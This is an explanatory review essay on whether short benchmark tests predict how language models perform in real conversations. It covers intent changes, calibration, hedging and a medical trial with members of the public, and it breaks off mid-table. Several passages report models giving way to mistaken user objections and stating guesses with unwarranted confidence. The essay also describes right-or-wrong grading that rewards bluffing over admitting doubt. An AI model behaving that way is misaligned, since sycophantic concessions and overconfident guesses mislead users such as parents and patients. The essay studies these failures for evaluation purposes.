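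Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine models in July 2026 with users who also change their minds. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that she is vegan, move the search to Brooklyn, or ask to book a table instead. The researchers start from an existing test question and work backwards, inventing earlier messages. By the final message, the user wants exactly what the original question asked, so the original answer key still applies.

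In Tack and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent after two changes of each type. Switching tasks alone lowered it to 87.5 per cent, while only adding information lowered it to 96 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment on problems from the same collection, GSM8K. That loss may be larger than the one GPT-5.5 showed with added information because Chen and colleagues split each problem as finely as possible, whereas Tack and colleagues delayed only two details. The models and their settings also differed. Current models still lose accuracy when information arrives over several turns or the task changes, but the size of the loss varies with the experiment.

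Some of the study's most dramatic results need careful interpretation. On a software repair test, GPT-5.1's score fell from 72 per cent to zero, largely because it reached its limit of 100 tool calls per message. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 86 to 84 per cent on the same 50 tasks.

Models can also do worse on a problem when the information stays the same and only the setting changes. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, gave eight models 800 travel problems, each once in isolation and once as the latest question in a conversation with a travel assistant. Seven of the models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 in isolation, and all eight did worse in conversation. In one example, the user wants the last train that arrives before sunset, at 19:57. A model that solved this problem in isolation chose a train arriving at 21:27 in the conversation,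 and gave the wrong time for sunset.

Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Adding a few earlier messages to the isolated problem lowered scores, and merging the conversation into one message raised them. Instructions to act as a travel assistant and descriptions of software tools also lowered scores somewhat. In conversation, the models gave shorter replies and showed less working. The researchers considered models that reason at length before replying too slow for a travel assistant. Such models might close part of the gap, but in the 2025 experiment the performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as that of the others.

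### How conversations go wrong

One common failure is answering too soon. On the programming and mathematics tasks, Laban and colleagues found that scores averaged 30.9 when a model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers before it knows about the melting snowballs has to assume something about them. But part of the difference may come from the rules. A conversation ends with the first correct answer, so a first attempt that is correct always comes in the last message and so counts as late.

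Models also build on their own mistakes. Laban and colleagues had the user restate every piece of information in one last message, then had the model try again. Across four tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, but it scored 90.9 per cent when the conversation began with the same list. GPT-4o had all the information it needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation lowered its score. Even correct programs were 27 per cent longer after a conversation than after a complete instruction, which suggests that they still contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

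This can't be the whole explanation, because the models did worse even in the travel conversations, where the researchers had written the earlier messages on both sides.

Models can also lose track of what the user said earlier. When a user introduced documents over eight messages, about 20 per cent of the citations in the final summary referred to documents from the last message, compared with 8 per cent for those from the second and third. Tests of conversational memory, such as the one with the graphics-card rule, are meant to isolate this problem. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 96 per cent of the time after two revisions, but 82 per cent after two switches of task. When they restated the user's current request to GPT-5.5 at every turn, its accuracy on database questions with task switches rose from 65 to 75 per cent, still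 below the 80 per cent it achieved with a single question. Losing track of the request therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the drop in accuracy.

A model can also use a detail that no longer applies. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user is buying four bags, considers two instead, and decides to stay with four. The right total is still $300, but a model may give the price for two. Across the eight models, a rejected suggestion like this lowered accuracy by 8.1 points in conversation and by 7.5 points when the whole exchange was in a single message. An auditor could therefore test for this weakness without simulating a conversation.

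These failures don't account for everything that goes wrong in real conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of dialogue understanding, examined 1,875 conversations from a review of failures in a large Chinese chatbot. It found the model at fault in 1,354 of them, and 47.5 per cent of those involved one of six failures specific to conversation. Most of the others involved invented facts, tool failures, gaps in expertise or safety problems, many of which a good single question might have exposed. Because the conversations came from reported failures, they don't show how common these faults are in ordinary use.

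### Giving way under pressure

A model that has kept track of everything may still drop a correct answer because the user objects. The simplest test of this kind of sycophancy is to ask "Are you sure?" after the model answers a question. Kartáč and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which asking for confirmation typically lowered performance, though the models it tested are long out of date.

With lettered options, the result is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of correct first answers, d the chance that the model drops a correct answer, and g the chance that it replaces a wrong answer with the right one:

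accuracy after the challenge = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)g

If an assistant first answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, then abandons 25 per cent of its right answers and corrects 10 per cent of its wrong ones when the user objects, its accuracy falls to 62 per cent. An assistant that never changes its answer stays at 80 per cent and looks better, so the test also needs cases in which the user's objection is right.

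In open conversation the user gives reasons, as the parent did about pasteurised honey, and the assistant can gradually give in. It might repeat that honey is unsafe before twelve months, then add that a little in cooked porridge should be fine. The same assistant might still choose C when asked for a letter, so the test would miss a concession that could harm the baby.

The lettered test could also make an assistant look more compliant than it is. "Are you sure?" gives it no new information, but it may take the question as a sign that its letter was wrong. In conversation it can ask what worries the user, or keep its answer and explain why. It also tends to rely on its earlier replies, which is harmful when the first answer was a guess but might help it keep a correct one. So we can't use how often an assistant switches answers on lettered questions to predict whether it will switch more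 or less often in conversation.

The large simulations don't settle this either, because their simulated users never press for a wrong answer. In Laban and colleagues' simulations, users only add information. In the 2026 experiments, they also revise their requests, and the model is supposed to follow the revisions. Good scores on these simulations show that an assistant can keep up with a cooperative user, which is a different skill from resisting a mistaken one.

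### Small errors over many replies

Even without pressure, a small chance of error can matter in a long conversation. If each reply is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the chance of fifty correct replies in a row is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

If an assistant gets each reply right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, about 40 per cent of its fifty-reply conversations would contain at least one error. At 98 per cent accuracy, about 64 per cent would. A 500-question test has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points at that level, so it could easily fail to distinguish between two such assistants.

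Real errors are not independent, however, and this can make long conversations more or less reliable than independence would predict. Suppose that 1 per cent of replies are wrong overall, but all the errors fall in the 2 per cent of conversations where the assistant misunderstood the user, and half of its replies there are wrong. Then 98 per cent of conversations contain no error at all. The average error rate per reply is the same as before, but users in the other 2 per cent of conversations get very bad advice.

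The error rate may also rise as a conversation goes on. If it climbs steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over fifty replies, the chance of a conversation with no errors is again about 0.36, although a test of first replies would show 99 per cent accuracy. Tack and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics kept falling as the user made more changes. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, most of the decline appeared as soon as the information was split in two, which doesn't fit a small, constant risk per reply.

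People and models can also repair errors. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which users reached the right answer to questions the model nearly always got wrong when it answered alone. In around 10 per cent of these, the model went from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one during the conversation. The calculation with 0.99 therefore illustrates how small error rates can add up over a long conversation, but an auditor has to measure whole conversations to find the actual failure rate.

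### Do short tests still rank models correctly?

Short tests could still rank models in the right order even if every model does worse in conversation. To check this, the table gives rank correlations between models' scores on complete instructions and their scores in conversation, calculated from the studies' published results.

| Study | Task | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Laban and colleagues | Average of five tasks (without summaries) | 15 | 0.90 |
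| Laban and colleagues | Python functions | 15 | 0.95 |
| Laban and colleagues | Commands to software tools | 15 | 0.54 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of four tasks | 8 | 0.49 |
| Tack and colleagues | Searching for information | 9 | 0.98 |
| Tack and colleagues | School mathematics | 9 | 0.86 |
| Tack and colleagues | Database queries | 9 | 0.21 |

The evidence here mostly supports the defenders. In the largest comparison, scores on single answers ranked 15 models in nearly the same order as their performance in long conversations, but badly overstated how well each would do. ChatBench also supports the defenders, since GPT-4o beat Llama in all five subjects, both when the models answered alone and when users went straight to the chatbot.

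The exceptions mostly involve models with similar scores on single questions. In the search task, those scores ranged from 17 to 65 per cent, and the models' order hardly changed in conversation. In the database task, they ranged from 61 to 80 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third place to last. With 100 questions per test, some of that change is due to chance. School mathematics doesn't fit the pattern, because all nine models scored above 95 per cent on single questions, but their order stayed largely the same in conversation.

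Some reversals are too large to be explained by close scores. On commands to software tools in the 2025 experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 per cent with complete instructions, about three points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 95.0. In conversation, Gemini fell to 36.3 and Llama to 71.0, which put Gemini about 35 points behind.

All these single-question scores except ChatBench's came from free responses, so the correlations don't measure any further loss from using lettered options. A hospital that has shortlisted assistants with single questions could then compare them in conversation. It could start with conversations far shorter than fifty messages, because holding back one important detail until the second message exposed much of the problem in 2025.

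## Does calibration on test questions predict good hedging?

An assistant that is sometimes wrong is safer to use if it signals which answers are doubtful. For the signal to help a parent, the assistant's confidence has to be lower when it is more likely to be wrong, its wording has to reflect that confidence, and the parent has to read the wording as intended. Multiple-choice tests can measure whether confidence matches accuracy, but it is harder to tell whether an assistant that does well on such a test also words its doubts well in conversation.

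### Measuring confidence with lettered options

Testers can take a model's confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, which gave 0.55 for the correct answer to the honey question. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Either way, a single answer can't show whether 55 per cent was the right figure, because the answer is simply right or wrong. Testers therefore sort many answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

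ECE = sum over all bins of (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. The table shows the calculation for an invented test of 100 questions.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Gap × n/N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 50% | 20 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 50 to 80% | 30 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 3.0 |
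| Above 80% | 50 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to 11.5 percentage points, or an ECE of 0.115. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gets 65 per cent of the questions right and is 65 per cent confident in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Another model might be 90 per cent confident in half of its answers, 40 per cent confident in the rest, and right exactly that often. It has the same accuracy and the same ECE, but a user would know which half to check. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), separates these two models. Lower scores are better, and the first model scores about 0.23 and the second about 0.17.

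The probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice options can be well calibrated, at least before a company turns the model into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after its initial training on text, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the distinction still matters because users talk to the model after the later stage.

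### Stated confidence and option probabilities

In their May 2026 audit, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured confidence both ways on the same questions. After each answer, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The table shows their results for five small models on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE from option probabilities | ECE from stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
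| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7 | 0.497 | 0.783 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Gemma, for example, was right about 16 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was about 94 per cent. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the same models' option probabilities, so a model could spread its probability over several letters and still report near-certainty. The best-calibrated model also differs between the two measures, and Mistral ranks second by option probabilities but fourth by stated confidence.

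The models were still overconfident when Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead. But both prompts used a high number to illustrate the answer format, 0.8 in one and 75% in the other, which may have led the models to give higher numbers. The problem also depended on difficulty, since stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than option probabilities on the four easier benchmarks.

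An auditor also has to decide whether to use the letter's raw probability or the one normalised over all the options, which were 0.22 and 0.55 in the honey question. If the model is right about half the time on such questions, the raw figure makes it look badly underconfident and the normalised figure makes it look slightly overconfident. Many papers don't report which probability they used. Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, switching between the two changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral's calibration on a sentiment test went from terrible (an ECE of 0.891) to excellent (0.066).

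With one wording of the questions, Mistral gave a readable confidence number in fewer than 5 per cent of its replies on three of the five benchmarks, although it usually gave one with other wordings. An auditor who averaged over all the wordings would have missed this failure. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out any combination in which fewer than 80 per cent of the replies had a readable number, because the replies that did have one might not be typical.

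The audit shows that a calibration figure means little unless the auditor reports how they obtained it. But it covered only small models and no open-ended text, so it can't show how large current assistants express doubt in conversation.

### What good hedging requires

Hedging in prose has to meet four separate demands. The wording should match the model's own uncertainty, so that "probably" means it has some doubt. The hedge should apply to the claim in doubt, not to the whole reply. The reader has to understand how much doubt the wording expresses, and the reply still has to help the reader decide what to do.

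Suppose a parent asks whether honey would help her daughter's cough but doesn't give the child's age. One assistant replies, "I'm only an AI and could be wrong. Honey may help with a cough, but it might not suit every child, so perhaps ask a doctor." Another replies, "Honey isn't safe if she's under one, because it can cause botulism in babies. If she's older, half a teaspoon to a teaspoon is safe and will probably ease the cough a little."

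A program that counted uncertain phrases would find four in the first reply ("could be wrong", "may", "might" and "perhaps") and one in the second. An LLM judge asked only whether the reply admits uncertainty might also prefer the first. But the first reply is equally vague about the benefit of honey, where the evidence is limited, and about the risk to babies, where it isn't. A parent with a ten-month-old could read it and still give the baby honey. The second reply is firm about the danger and tentative about the benefit, and it tells the parent what to do in either case.

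### Do the words match the model's confidence?

Researchers have developed a measure for the first two demands. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split each reply into separate claims and used a language model to rate how decisively the reply states each one, from 0 to 1. To estimate the model's own confidence in a claim, they had it answer the question 20 more times and checked how many of the new replies agreed. The faithfulness of a reply with N claims is:

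faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × sum of |decisiveness − confidence|

If all 20 new replies agree that babies shouldn't have honey and 14 agree that it eases coughs, the model's confidence in the two claims is 1.0 and 0.7. A reply that states them with decisiveness 1.0 and 0.7 gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1. A reply that states both flatly gets 0.85, and one with a blanket disclaimer that lowers both to 0.5 gets 0.65. The targeted hedge correctly scores highest. However, a model that repeats the same false claim in all 20 replies and states it firmly also gets a perfect score, because faithfulness compares the wording with the model's confidence and not with the facts.

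Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. They averaged faithfulness with every level of confidence counting equally, so a model couldn't score well just by being sure of most of its answers. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often worded their answers decisively even when their repeated replies disagreed. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

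Those figures are less impressive than they look, because a model that hedged every claim to 0.5 would score 0.75 by the same formula. The blanket hedging that fails the parent can therefore still get a high average. Liu and colleagues also measured the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which constant hedging can't improve. Across datasets, the correlation was weak for 14 of the 16 models.

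The most relevant comparison for an auditor is between faithful wording and expected calibration error (ECE). If good calibration went with good hedging, a model would hedge more faithfully on datasets where its ECE was lower, so the correlation would be negative. It was clearly negative for only one of the 16 models. It was weak for most of the others and moderately positive for several, meaning that those models hedged more faithfully where they were worse calibrated.

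Some methods designed to improve calibration lowered faithfulness. One prompts the model to recall relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. In tests of four models on four datasets, it cut faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. A simpler method, which rescales the model's probabilities, did little harm and improved faithfulness in half of the tests. So an auditor can't assume that better calibration will either improve or damage the wording.

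This is the best available evidence against using calibration as a proxy for hedging, but the correlations compare datasets for the same model, so they don't show whether a well-calibrated assistant hedges better than a badly calibrated one. Liu and colleagues also calculated ECE from the agreement between repeated replies, not from the probabilities of option letters. The models they tested, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are outdated.

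Liu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by instructing the model to reflect on how sure it is and express that in its answer. This raised faithfulness by up to 61 per cent, and human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple instruction 83 per cent of the time. A deployer may therefore be able to improve how a model words its confidence without retraining it.

### A model's private vocabulary

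A model might also use hedges consistently but differently from people. If "perhaps" always meant that it was 90 per cent sure, a reader could learn to translate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it, again measured by checking repeated replies. They then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

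Within one dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned how much confidence "probably" conveys in GPT-5's answers about science could be misled by the same word in its answers on another subject. For several models, the confidence behind a phrase was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so the meaning of the phrase changed with the difficulty of the questions.

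The phrases were also hard to tell apart because their average confidence levels were close together. Most models kept the phrases in much the same order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27, but it did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For many of these models, a reader can therefore learn more from whether the model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

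Liu and Cohan used short answers and told the models to use at most one uncertain phrase per sentence. A long reply can express doubt in other ways, such as by setting out two possibilities or explaining what would change the advice. Their results don't show whether models do this well.

### How people respond to hedges

Even a perfectly faithful hedge fails if the reader ignores or misunderstands it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a game in which people see a question, such as what the capital of Palau is, and an AI agent's answer with a phrase like "I'm certain". The questions were hard so that people would have to judge by the wording rather than their own knowledge. Participants relied heavily on the answers by default, and the researchers concluded that even small mismatches between wording and accuracy could do lasting harm.

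*Rel-A.I* (2024) built on this design. Participants saw a question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I'm sure it's", so the answer couldn't influence them. Relying on the agent when it was right was the only way to earn a positive score. The researchers measured reliance instead of asking about trust, because reliance can be observed in what people do. This makes the method useful for an audit, since a parent who says she is skeptical of chatbots may still follow their advice.

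*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used a similar task and found overreliance in English and four other languages. It also cites earlier evidence that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so "The capital is Tarawa" can be more persuasive than "I'm certain it's Tarawa". This makes the default behavior in *MetaFaith* more worrying, because people may rely on a model's plainly stated guess as much as they would if it claimed certainty.

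Rathi and colleagues also measured how often firmly worded answers were wrong. They gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from MMLU and prompted it to include a phrase about its certainty. In English, 11 per cent of the answers it worded with near-total certainty were wrong. The prompts contained five confident and five uncertain examples in random order, so the model may have copied some of its wording from the examples, regardless of how uncertain it was. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the rate for newer models could be quite different.

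Readers also don't fully agree on how strong a hedge is. When three people sorted GPT-4o's English phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.45. An assistant could choose its words carefully and still leave some users more confident than others. Trivia games can't show how a worried parent would react to a hedge, but they show that an auditor needs human readers, or a well-tested substitute, to find out whether a hedge works.

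### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading can also discourage models from admitting doubt. On an ordinary test, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that companies choose and train models to do well on such tests, and that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

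In the earlier four-option example, random guessing raised a model's score from 60 to 70 out of 100. A leaderboard would therefore rank a model that guesses above an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence threshold t, which the instructions state openly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

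expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70 per cent it loses 0.2, and at 75 per cent it breaks even. On the honey question, the model with a confidence of 0.55 should abstain, because it would lose 0.8 points on average by answering.

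The same rule reverses the ranking of the two strategies:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abstains when it doesn't know | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses when it doesn't know | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Removing the answer options from a test would not remove the incentive to bluff, because other formats also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including free-response mathematics and software repair as well as multiple choice. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge and gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" might score lower than a fair reply containing an invented fact.

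The same problem arises when companies use right-or-wrong rewards in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such rewards often worsen a model's calibration and lead it to give more wrong answers in other subject areas. When they added a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward, accuracy and calibration improved.

### Can abstention repair the test?

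Defenders of multiple choice can reply that the scoring is at fault and is easy to fix. Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers or used to, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. An auditor could keep the same questions and answer key, add "I don't know" as an option, and run the test at several thresholds. A model that abstains more as the penalty rises has a usable sense of its own uncertainty. A hospital could set its own threshold, perhaps t = 0.9 with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers about doses.

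In the peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to four newer models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a company seeking a high score would have left it out. When the instructions stated the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, abstaining makes no sense, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

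The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three in four attempted answers were right, even though the models had been instructed to answer only when they were more than 75% confident. This clearly shows overconfidence, which plain accuracy would have hidden. The questions were free-response, but the rule works the same way with lettered options.

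The repair therefore resolves the objection that tests reward bluffing, and it gives better evidence than accuracy about whether a model can detect its likely errors. But it can't measure most of what good hedging requires, because the model can only answer or abstain. A model that can rule out only the two youngest ages in the honey question is 50 per cent sure, so with a threshold of 0.75 it should say "I don't know" and score zero. In conversation, the best reply would be that a baby shouldn't have any honey, but that the model isn't sure at what age it becomes safe. This reply limits the doubt to the claim that is uncertain and could protect the child, but the test would give it no more credit than "I don't know".

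Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover other ways to signal uncertainty, such as hedging, omitting doubtful details and asking questions. The framework also doesn't cover errors that depend on something the user hasn't mentioned. When the parent doesn't give her daughter's age, the model may need to ask for it even if it is certain of every rule about honey.

A parent also doesn't announce a penalty for mistakes. The assistant has to work out for itself that a wrong answer about botulism would do more harm than one about how honey tastes. It doesn't have to make that judgment on a test that states the stakes in its instructions.

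## Do test scores predict safety in a particular task?

An assistant that slightly overstates how much honey a three-year-old can have does little harm, but if it recommends honey for a ten-month-old, the baby could get botulism. An accuracy score counts each mistake as one error. To judge safety, an auditor needs to know which mistakes an assistant makes in a given task and what people do with its advice. Medicine is a good field for checking whether test scores reveal this, because researchers have tested the same models on exam questions and with members of the public.

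AI models already score close to the maximum on medical exams. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, cites a score of 96 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) on MedQA, a multiple-choice test drawn from the US medical licensing exam.

### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Raman and colleagues traced a loss of 61 percentage points in this study between a model working alone and people using it.

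Three doctors wrote ten cases about people who fall ill in everyday life, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read one or two cases as if they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

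Participants in three groups discussed their cases with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full cases directly to the models.

Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

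Even when tested without users, a model could recognize an illness and still recommend the wrong level of care. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2 per cent of cases, the highest rate of the three models, but recommended the right level of care in only 48.8 per cent, the lowest. The level of care often matters more for safety, because a person who suspects the wrong illness but goes to hospital will still see a doctor, while one who names the right illness but stays at home may not get treatment in time.

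### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the models mentioned a relevant condition at all.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone (%) | Mentioned one in conversation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

On average, the models scored about 26 points lower in conversation than alone, and users' final answers scored at least 34 points lower still. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but the conversation figures have margins of error of about 6 points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

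To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Participants could read the whole case, but it deliberately included irrelevant details, so, like the parent in the honey example, they had to work out which details mattered. Doctors interview patients to find out the relevant details, and an assistant that gives medical advice needs to do the same.

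The models made mistakes of their own. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Users gave an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34 per cent would have been correct, so the conversations barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confident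 wording is a poor guide when an assistant states guesses as firmly as facts.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also tested whether cheaper methods would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their ten cases, then compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching case. The models usually scored above 60 per cent, roughly the pass mark for people. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model's score was higher than its users' accuracy in choosing the level of care, and in all 30 it was higher than their accuracy in identifying conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the answer right.

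The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a hospital could not have used them to find the topics on which patients would need more help. This is stronger evidence against using exam scores as a proxy than the difference in level between the two. But some of the scores are based on very few questions, with only six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. A score of 80 per cent on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points. A question that mentions pneumonia may also test something other than recognizing it. Both problems would weaken the correlation even if the models' knowledge did affect users' results.

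The 30 comparisons come from ten topics and only three models, so they provide little evidence about whether patients do better with a model that has a higher overall score. Testing that would require a similar trial with many more models.

Simulated patients also poorly predicted the results with real people. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations, using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD, a 2025 framework for testing whether models can diagnose patients through conversation. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

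When choosing the level of care, simulated patients did somewhat better on the cases that real users found easier. A 10-point increase in the simulated patients' accuracy went with a 2- to 3-point increase in real users' accuracy, depending on the model. When naming conditions, the simulated patients' accuracy was unrelated to that of real users. An auditor who relied on these simulations would have overestimated how well people would do and had little idea which cases would cause trouble.

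The trial has limits. Participants used three models in 2024 that are now out of date. None of the participants was ill, so the study couldn't measure the effects of fear or pain, and the cases covered common conditions whose symptoms many people know. Newer models may ask better questions or present fewer, clearer suggestions. But Chen and colleagues and Tack and colleagues found in 2026 that they still lose accuracy when users supply information in pieces, so at least part of the problem probably remains. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

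### Do medical tests agree on the best system?

If the same assistant came first on every medical test, an auditor would have some reason to trust the ranking even without a trial. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an alternative to exam questions. The tested model writes the next reply in a health conversation, and an LLM judge grades that reply against criteria written by physicians.

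For the message about the coughing child, a rubric might award five points for asking the child's age or covering both cases, and three for explaining the risk of botulism. It might deduct eight for recommending honey without mentioning age. Such a rubric can penalize an omission, which a multiple-choice question about honey can't. But its writers have to decide in advance what a good reply contains. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) also points out that HealthBench grades only the final response, so it can miss problems that appear only over a whole conversation.

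*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with systems built for doctors. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2026. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the published version tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

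EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the general-purpose models beat both clinical systems on exam questions, HealthBench and real queries from physicians. The same type of system did better on all three tests, but the best model differed. Gemini led on the exam questions, while GPT led on HealthBench, scoring almost 9 points more than Gemini.

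*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 practising US physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty. Each system's score is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, so zero means it won and lost equally often.

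| System | Exam questions (%) | HealthBench (%) | Physicians' preference on accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
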